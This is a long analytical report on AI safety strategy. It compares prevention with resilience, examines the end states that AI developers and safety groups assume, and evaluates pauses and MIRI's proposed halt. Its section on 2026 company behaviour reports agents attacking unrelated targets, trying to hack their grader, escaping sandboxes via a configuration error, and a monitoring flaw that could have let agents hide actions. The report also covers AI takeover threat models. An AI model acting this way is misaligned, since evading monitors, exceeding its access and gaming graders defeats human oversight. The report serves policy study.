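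Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they work. Casper cites their paper when he calls for better disaster preparedness. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would classify the avoidance measures in that paper as prevention, so a budget for "adaptation" or "resilience" can include a lot of prevention.

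The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes ways to measure resilience to advanced AI, points out a tension between preserving a system through a shock and changing it. Which of these people should fund depends partly on how long they expect the danger to last. Backup generators and stockpiles may be enough for a few dangerous years. A longer danger can justify slow, disruptive work, such as replacing the insecure software that hospitals and power companies use.

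### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and want governments to make resilience the centre of AI policy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, not as a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence. They want to reduce the harm that accidents and attacks cause, and to make it less likely that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, causes any harm.

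They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so they think enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Relying on a few models would also create single points of failure. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms could spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

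Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the break-even example as a guide to policy. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are too few similar past events and no precise models to derive them from. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Their argument about estimates is a good reason to distrust a forecast of 0.05 points a year. But anyone dividing a limited budget between two harmless policies still has to judge which will do more good and for how long.

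In May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gave a political explanation for the neglect of resilience. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and many hospitals, schools and companies to improve their own defences. Restricting an AI company may need only an order from the president. Restriction also puts the cost on the company that created the risk, which many people find satisfying.

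Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions could gain a few months at most, because publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. They accept that delaying a release might help in the short run if it gives defenders time to prepare.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds her strategy around this delay. She observes that the best models cost more to train each year, while matching any fixed level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. A government can therefore watch the few companies building the most advanced systems, but it can only briefly stop a particular capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from spreading.

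She uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when the best models first gain a capability and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these only as a sketch because she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

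If the buffer lasts six months but the defences take two years to build, the world is exposed for 18 months. At a hazard of 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 16%. Delaying the capability's spread by another six months reduces this to about 11%. If nobody were building the defences, the delay would only postpone the danger.

Prevention and resilience can therefore make each other more valuable, and Toner supports limited efforts to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. She also wants better forecasts so that people can start preparing earlier. Some AI companies already test how much their models help people make biological weapons, and she thinks the results justify starting on defences now. Each new dangerous capability begins another period of preparation, so the work has no obvious end if AI keeps advancing.

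### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to develop defensive technology faster without giving more power to central authorities. He calls this "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He fears that if attacking is easier than defending, the result will be either a catastrophe or a protector who stays in charge forever.

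In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because buildings filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and most put on masks when the devices beep. As an illustration, if each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, air filters that halve transmission would lower that number to 1.25, and the outbreak would still grow. Masks and staying at home, if they cut transmission by 30%, would lower it only to 1.75. Together, these measures would lower it to less than 0.9, and the outbreak would die out.

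The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later, people can't wait for better defences and must also slow down the dangerous technology. In response, he suggests holding people legally liable for harm from AI. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would encourage them to secure it.

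If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. One version would make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, approved their use every week. He therefore accepts that resilience may not be enough if the danger is close, and this fallback is a fairly centralised form of prevention.

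### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of how AI safety spending is split between prevention and resilience. One of the largest public commitments comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026, it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*).

The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, describes that figure as a minimum in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The money covers medical research, the effects of AI on jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. Part of it counts towards a longer-term commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. Taylor doesn't say how the foundation will divide either sum.

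Even the amount for AI resilience would not show how much goes to containing and recovering from harm. Taylor's heading includes protecting children who use AI, strengthening biosecurity and making AI models safer. Testing models and developing safety standards are mostly prevention. The biosecurity programme covers prevention as well as detecting outbreaks and limiting their damage.

Kapoor and Narayanan give no totals for government spending, but they call the American record on resilience underwhelming. In May 2026, they were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, all of which have support from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. A full count of government spending would be difficult because much of what would help, such as backup generators for hospitals and vaccines for health agencies, is bought regardless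 of what the buyers expect from AI and isn't labeled as AI spending.

The split is better measured in climate policy. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2023 OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance went to adaptation. The estimate shows that funders can track such a split once they agree on categories. But 27% isn't a target for AI, because sea walls and drought-resistant crops can reduce much of the damage from a warmer climate, while some AI disasters might leave nobody able to adapt.

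### If an AI takes control

Resilience may do very little against an AI that is trying to kill everyone or hold power permanently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a deliberate attacker, unlike an asteroid or a virus, can anticipate its victims' survival plans. Against a capable enough AI, e might be close to 100% however much anyone had spent on shelters.

Toner says that her strategy is meant for misuse by people and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than humans. Bernardi and colleagues propose that government agencies respond to loss of control by removing harmful AI decision-makers from important positions, but agencies can do that only while they still have more power than the AI.

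This limit can matter more than how long the danger lasts. Suppose the protection in the break-even example does nothing against an AI takeover, but would remove 0.05 points a year if it worked against every threat. If takeover accounts for half of the risk, breaking even takes 40 years instead of 20. If it accounts for 90%, it takes 200 years. Someone who expects the danger to last a century but thinks nearly all of it comes from takeover should still prefer the one-off fix.

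Some resilience could help before an AI gains control, since it would need computers, money or materials to do so. Secure data centres and screening of DNA orders would make computers and materials harder for both human and AI attackers to get. Spending on resilience to smaller disasters can also keep prevention working. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights there that planes could not use their usual separate routes. A large cyberattack might similarly disrupt the regulators and companies watching for a dangerous AI.

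### Will defences keep up?

Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of cybersecurity to answer the concern that attackers may improve faster than defenders. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems.

They concede that earlier transitions were painful. At one time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. The record of earlier transitions is therefore more reassuring for a large software company than for a hospital that takes a year to install updates.

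Protection is also likely to become obsolete faster in some fields than in others. In the table, protection that loses 5% of its effect a year never catches up with the one-off fix. Many cyber defences probably lose their value faster than that, so they have to be worth their cost within a few years. Ventilation and plans for restarting a power grid should last much longer, which makes them better investments for someone who expects permanent vigilance.

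### Does protection encourage risk-taking?

People may take more risks if they know that others will limit the damage. Ehrlich and Becker also studied how insurance affects people's efforts to prevent losses, as the blog Healthcare Economist notes. In the formula for extinction risk, a 20% cut in e does not lower the risk if it makes developers so complacent that c rises by 25%.

The risk from complacency is greatest when protection works well against ordinary disasters but poorly against the worst ones. If defences kept accidents small, developers might release new systems faster, raising the chance of an AI takeover that those defences could not stop. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would reduce this effect, but no court could collect damages after human extinction.

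Prevention can lead governments to neglect other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments rely only on restricting access to AI, a breakthrough that made training much cheaper would do more damage. A sensible budget would therefore set aside some money in case its main defence fails, even if that defence looks reliable now.

### Investments that pay either way

Some protection starts working soon enough to be worthwhile even if the danger ends early. If the budget in the break-even example could buy protection that removed 0.25 points a year, the protection would overtake the one-off fix after four years. Most people who expect the danger from AI to end would still want such protection.

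Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" policies, which they expect to help whether AI remains a normal technology or becomes a superintelligence. The policies include early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also make sense whether we expect the danger from AI to end or to last, because they can help prevent a catastrophe in the next few years and keep helping for decades. Disease monitoring and screening of DNA orders also reduce biological risks that would exist without AI.

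Open releases of powerful models are more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor think they promote resilience by increasing competition and making AI widely available for defence, but acknowledge that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing open releases cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Being ready to change course is less useful here than with most other policies, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

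## What endings do AI developers' strategies assume?

AI companies make many of the choices discussed so far, such as how fast to develop a model and when to release it. Few of them have said plainly whether they expect the danger to end. Asking whether a company names an end state, what is supposed to make that state safe, who maintains it, and what happens if it fails can help show what the company assumes.

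Of six leading developers, only Safe Superintelligence has described a plan that resembles a one-time exit from the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic often write as though humanity is passing through a dangerous period, but most of the measures they proposed in 2026 would need people to run them indefinitely. All six say least about what happens if they fail.

### OpenAI's charter and early plans

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its mission was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. It feared that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. It said this might apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

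OpenAI's charter doesn't describe a state of lasting safety or assign anyone work after AGI arrives. Its promise to join the leading project suggests that OpenAI saw building AGI as one main event, since the promise makes less sense if new leading projects will keep appearing for decades. But OpenAI never wrote that the danger would end once AGI was built.

In 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then scale it up with large amounts of computing power. This was the closest OpenAI came to describing a technical way to end the danger, though careless people could still have built unsafe systems after those problems were solved. The team working on the plan broke up in May 2024. OpenAI's leaders had also proposed an international inspectorate for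 the most advanced projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 and has no end date.

By March 2025, OpenAI had stopped describing AGI as a single moment and called the first AGI one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That November, it compared the protection society would need against AI to cybersecurity, where software, standards, monitoring and emergency teams keep the risks of the internet tolerable without eliminating them. Nobody expects cybersecurity work to end, so the comparison implies that the danger from AI would also require permanent vigilance.

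### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI still hopes that AI will do much of the work of making AI safe. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects such a system to help solve alignment, secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

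The plan resembles the one from 2023, but OpenAI is now more cautious about where it leads. An automated researcher could also speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI says its reasons for automating research are not reasons to pursue self-improvement quickly, and that the decision to proceed must depend on human control and informed democratic choices. It also admits it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

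In a November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, when the agents worked on their own. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and each succeeded independently, agents with a 35% success rate would finish only about 0.5% of projects without help. At a 90% success rate, they would finish 59%. Steady progress on short tasks could therefore cause a sudden jump in what agents can do alone, and leave people little time to decide whether to proceed.

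Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September about the need to make the transition to a world with incredibly intelligent machines go well, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026). A transition eventually ends, but the safeguards he wants might be permanent. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) describes his suggestion that companies' voluntary safety policies could become mandatory standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), reads Pachocki as also accepting that OpenAI can't solve the problem alone.

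### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI moved further from assuming a one-time exit from the danger. In *People must remain in control of the future*, CEO Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, solving alignment would not end the danger.

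The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. One missing detail is who would enforce the limits. As training costs fall, more organisations will be able to afford a system above any fixed limit, so enforcing it would become harder every year.

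OpenAI also wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. Engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Exame, Pachocki had already proposed something similar in September and conceded that no laboratory had solved the problem satisfactorily.

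Like any permanent safeguard, safety cases can keep the danger low forever only if they become more reliable. If each one had a 0.5% chance of wrongly clearing a system that then caused a catastrophe, a hundred of them would carry a combined risk of about 39%. But OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which suggests that the chance of error may rise.

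OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions and usually goes with greater ability. But developers can also make a model much more capable by training it to act as an agent, which need not improve its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore miss some of the most dangerous progress, but OpenAI also proposes using other tests.

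OpenAI says that if it fails, it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. That is a serious commitment if OpenAI keeps it, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building superintelligence. OpenAI wants every leading developer to make the same promise but doesn't explain what should happen if one refuses.

### Amodei's democratic coalition

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described an end state more clearly in 2024 than he has since. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that a coalition of democracies could gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and limiting its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Eventually, even its strongest adversaries might prefer to accept. He called the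 hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The coalition would maintain this state, and its lead would protect it from dictatorships, much as in Aschenbrenner's argument. But the coalition would have to stay ahead, remain democratic and keep its own AI systems under control. If it had a 1% chance each year of failing at each of these, its chance of succeeding at all three for fifty years would be only 22%. So Amodei described an end to the contest between democracies and dictatorships, but the danger from AI itself would still need managing.

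The physicist Max Tegmark objected at the time that nobody knew how to control such powerful systems, so winning the race might mean losing control to the AI. Amodei hoped a lead would give democracies the power to set the terms on which countries use AI, but he didn't claim it would solve the control problem. In 2026, Anthropic still argued that democracies must lead so they can shape the rules and norms for powerful AI systems.

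### From a rite of passage to a speed limit

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Adolescence and rites of passage both end, so the metaphors suggest that the danger will end too. But adults still have to manage the powers they have gained, and Amodei may have meant only that humanity must learn to manage the powers it gains. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads the essay as affirming Anthropic's commitment to racing.

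The next month, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause training. The first version, from 2023, had set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability and committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. Amodei's later view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead would help explain the change, because keeping a promise to pause whatever rivals do could lose the whole lead.

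By September, Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked another company's systems. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among democracies, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments where compliance could be verified. He said that pacing did not mean halting progress.

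"Pacing the Frontier" is also the name of an open letter by employees of leading AI companies, and Amodei linked to it when he adopted pacing as his goal. OpenAI took up the same language, though endorsing pacing did not commit either OpenAI or Anthropic to a particular speed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took his staff through three pacing proposals, and predicted that getting all the leading developers to agree on a method would be hard.

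Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. The size of the reduction depends on how fast safety research progresses. Two years would cut a 20% risk to about 16% if research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and to 5% if it removed half. Amodei expects rapid progress because researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and act in the world. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers.

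*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which implies that a less dangerous stretch follows. It adds that people can never reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them very small. That is compatible both with expecting the danger to end and with expecting it never to end.

Amodei's proposals for American law look much more like permanent vigilance. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists mandatory tests, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that a model could cross only if its safety had improved to match. Amodei compares these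 rules to those for aviation and medicines, which people don't expect to be repealed once flying and drugs are safe.

He also proposes a speed limit. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. If a new generation takes 180 days to develop, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 255 days and slow progress by about 29%. If AI reduced development time to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by 71%. Even if development became instantaneous, the wait would allow only about five generations a year.

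The speed limit would therefore have little effect now and a large one during an intelligence explosion. But it limits only how often a new model can help build its successor, not how much more capable each successor is. Five very large jumps in a year could still be too many. The agency could extend the waiting period, so its judgement would matter more than the period's initial length.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks acceptable. He thinks Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and getting competitors to copy its safety practices. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company or how its stopping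 would protect people from other developers.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's main technical plan, a 2025 paper on AGI safety, covers AI up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. Its researchers leave more powerful systems for later, when they hope AI will help with the work. They assume AI will improve fairly smoothly, so that what they learn from one generation will apply to the next. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, the company adds safeguards as its models reach dangerous levels of capability.

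In July 2026, Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, proposed a regulatory framework with a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that other AI leaders endorsed it. Neither document names an end state, but such a body would have work to do for as long as companies kept building new models, so Hassabis seems to expect vigilance to last a long time.

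Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, has described the future he wants AI to bring but not how to keep that future safe. In a 2025 letter, he wrote that everyone should have a "personal superintelligence" that helps them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with central control of the technology. Under its safety framework from the same year, Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company couldn't reduce.

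Spreading superintelligence widely might prevent one group from seizing power, but it would make misuse harder to control. If Bostrom's guess about would-be mass killers is right, over 8,000 of them would have a superintelligence's help. Meta's safeguards would have to stop all of them for as long as the systems existed. Meta's documents therefore imply permanent vigilance, though Zuckerberg did not describe the strategy that way.

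When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. If an AI could be relied on to have this motive, controlling it could be unnecessary. But an AI could find people interesting and still treat them badly, as scientists often do with laboratory mice. xAI's later risk framework relies on more ordinary measures, such as tests and restrictions on misuse, and doesn't name an end state.

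### A straight shot to safe superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The founders described it as a "straight-shot" laboratory whose only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence. They planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without pressure to sell anything in the meantime.

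This plan treats the product, a safe superintelligence, as the end state. The founders did not explain who would control the superintelligence, what it would do about unsafe systems built by others, or what would happen if safety fell behind. The plan would end the danger only if a safe superintelligence would protect the world from unsafe ones. We can infer that the founders believed it would.

Sutskever later became less committed to the straight shot. In a November 2025 interview, he said he had come to place more value on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see how powerful it was. He also worried that a world in which everyone had an AI acting for them would be precarious, because people might stop taking part in decisions. He said one solution, though he didn't like it, was for people to become partly AI themselves.

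The table summarises each company's published position and the ending a reader can infer from it.

| Developer and dates | End state named | What makes it safe | Who maintains it | If it fails | Inferred ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018–2026 | None | Limits and safety cases | Not settled | Don't build superintelligence | Vigilance |
| Anthropic, 2023–2026 | Lasting democratic lead (2024), none since | Alignment, pacing and outside checks | Democracies, regulators and evaluators | Stop if safe AI seems impossible | Dangerous passage, then vigilance |
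| Google DeepMind, 2024–2026 | None | Safeguards at each capability level | The company and a proposed standards body | Hold back the model | Vigilance |
| Meta, 2025 | Personal superintelligence for all | Wide access and company safeguards | The company | Stop developing the model | Vigilance |
| xAI, 2023–2025 | None | AI's curiosity, tests and restrictions | The company | Restrict its own systems | Unclear |
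| Safe Superintelligence, 2024–2025 | Safe superintelligence | Safety research that stays ahead | Not stated | Not stated | Exit |

### How the companies behaved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it improved its security, testing and monitoring. But it did not "halt all research", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

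In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

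The pause seems to have been useful, but outsiders could not confirm that it had solved the problem. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, disclosed that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

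Companies also restricted finished models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model only a limited release in September because it could carry out cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had not yet released its Mythos model to the general public for similar reasons. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

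On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay, which would last at least six weeks and longer if security had not improved enough by January. The company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work but continued smaller-scale research (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

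In February, Anthropic dropped a formal promise to pause, but by late October it had chosen to delay training. OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September, though it had never promised to. Written policies were a poor guide to what these companies would do, at least for short pauses. A long pause would be much harder for them, because it would cost more and give competitors time to catch up.

The delays were also small compared with the pace of development. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, Anthropic would achieve about 1.8 times as much in a year as it had at the earlier pace. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delays probably slowed progress less than that.

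Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can tell when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in an investor document in October, before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. The delay could still be sincere, since a company can have both commercial and safety reasons, but this makes it weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if waiting threatened its survival. Outside evaluators could make such claims easier to check, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, partly to avoid helping others go faster.

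OpenAI and Anthropic behaved as if they were maintaining a dangerous system. They found specific faults, held back work while they fixed them, and planned to resume. Neither waited for researchers to solve alignment or for governments to sign a lasting agreement. A company that expected to need permanent vigilance would act this way, but so might one that expected the danger to end in ten years.

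### Does a pause assume that the danger will end?

A pause makes sense only if people will be safer when it ends, but the danger need not be over by then. Suppose powerful AI carries a constant 1% annual risk of catastrophe for as long as people use it. Without a pause, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving the next 50 years. If a one-year pause led to better safeguards that permanently halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 78%. If the pause only delayed the start, the chance would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points.

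The Straits Times quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". On this view, a slowdown lasts until institutions are ready to start managing the danger. Siegler compares the situation in August 2026 to a motor race in which drivers slow down behind a safety car until the track is clear. The race then resumes, but the safety car may have to come out again.

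Amodei's hope for an extra year or two relies more on the danger being concentrated in one period. Alignment research done before models reach critical capabilities may still help afterwards. But if later models bring new problems that this research doesn't solve, developers will need more time for each of them. A company that needed six weeks for every annual generation would be waiting about 12% of the time, indefinitely. Companies might accept this delay if all of them had to wait, but a company that waited alone would fall further behind with each generation.

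A developer that uses its whole lead on one pause is betting that it won't need another, and so is a government that persuades its rivals to accept a costly halt only once. Short pauses for repairs and waiting periods for every new model don't depend on that bet, so they can be part of a plan for permanent vigilance.

### Why leave the ending open?

OpenAI and Anthropic have given good reasons for not naming a final state. Nobody knows what future systems will be like or which safeguards will work on them. OpenAI therefore wants limits that can change as safety research advances and people's abilities grow. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. It also reports that he proposes no values for the capability thresholds. A threshold set in 2026 could soon be too strict or too lax.

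Another reason is that companies should not decide humanity's future. OpenAI calls the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer". That is better than a company imposing an ending on everyone, but companies still influence the answer if they keep building more capable systems while society decides. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If he is right about how slow they are, and companies leave the decision to them without slowing AI development, the decision may come too late.

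Competition gives companies a further reason to avoid firm commitments. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that promised to stop at a fixed point might lose the lead to one that had made no such promise. This is a good argument for common rules, but it also suits companies that want to keep selling new models, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more.

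Companies could leave the ending open and still be more specific about failure. They could publish the evidence that would make them stop, name the people outside the company who could order it, and explain how long the safeguards would keep working if the company went bankrupt or changed its leaders. Of the six companies' proposals, Amodei's, for regulators who can block training, comes closest. It would need an act of Congress, and until one passes, each company decides for itself when to stop and restart.

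## What endings do safety groups' and strategists' proposals assume?

Anyone who wants governments to stop or slow AI development needs some idea of when it should resume. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describe four scenarios and ask what a successful end state would be for each. They define a "victory state" as one with low ongoing existential risk from advanced AI. Like Ord's definition of existential security, theirs doesn't specify how much work it takes to keep the risk low.

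### Four scenarios and their endings

In the scenario Barnett and Scher prefer, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use it to impose a halt. In a US national project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. In a light-touch scenario, private companies keep developing AI with little interference. In another scenario, the great powers hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

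The national project looks most like a one-time exit. Once the United States had its advantage, it could close down competing projects and force other countries to accept its terms. But Barnett and Scher also ask how little the United States could intervene in other countries and still keep the world stable, and they give AI-enabled surveillance as an example of intervention. If that surveillance could never stop, the world would still need permanent vigilance after the race ended.

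They also list seven things the project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, building aligned systems and preventing an authoritarian takeover at home. If each had an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance of all seven going well would be 48%. At 80% each, it would be 21%.

Barnett and Scher can imagine three good endings for the light-touch scenario. A company's AI might give the United States the same decisive advantage as a national project. Defensive technology might become so strong that nobody's AI posed a serious threat, as Buterin hopes. Finally, the United States and China might agree to monitor each other while both advanced slowly. They think all three endings require alignment to be fairly easy, and they doubt that defences against biological weapons could ever be good enough. In their view, neither the light-touch scenario nor the threat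 of sabotage clearly leads to a victory state.

### MIRI's proposed halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a halt could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the one in the Illinois audit law. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a country kept developing dangerous AI anyway, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions and eventually disrupt the work themselves.

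The halt would have to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

As with the Illinois threshold, better algorithms would soon make a fixed limit on computing outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in about four years. The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but after ten years it would have to be nearly 60,000 times lower, and a single H100 chip could reach it in about five hours.

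They therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence as well. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of its present pace, the original limit would block today's 10^26-operation systems for about 42 years instead of four.

The coalition might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and there was a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Lifting the halt would therefore replace one kind of supervision with another. The danger would end only if the project then built something that made the supervision unnecessary. Barnett and Scher say one drawback of a halt is that it is "not a complete strategy".

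### How long should a halt last?

Barnett and Scher want the halt to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". Binder's model of when to deploy superintelligence shows what someone would have to believe to choose among these lengths. The next table gives the best wait if the background hazard is 0.1% a year.

| Risk of deploying today | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year |
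|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 39 years | 170 years |
| 99% | 46 years | 239 years |
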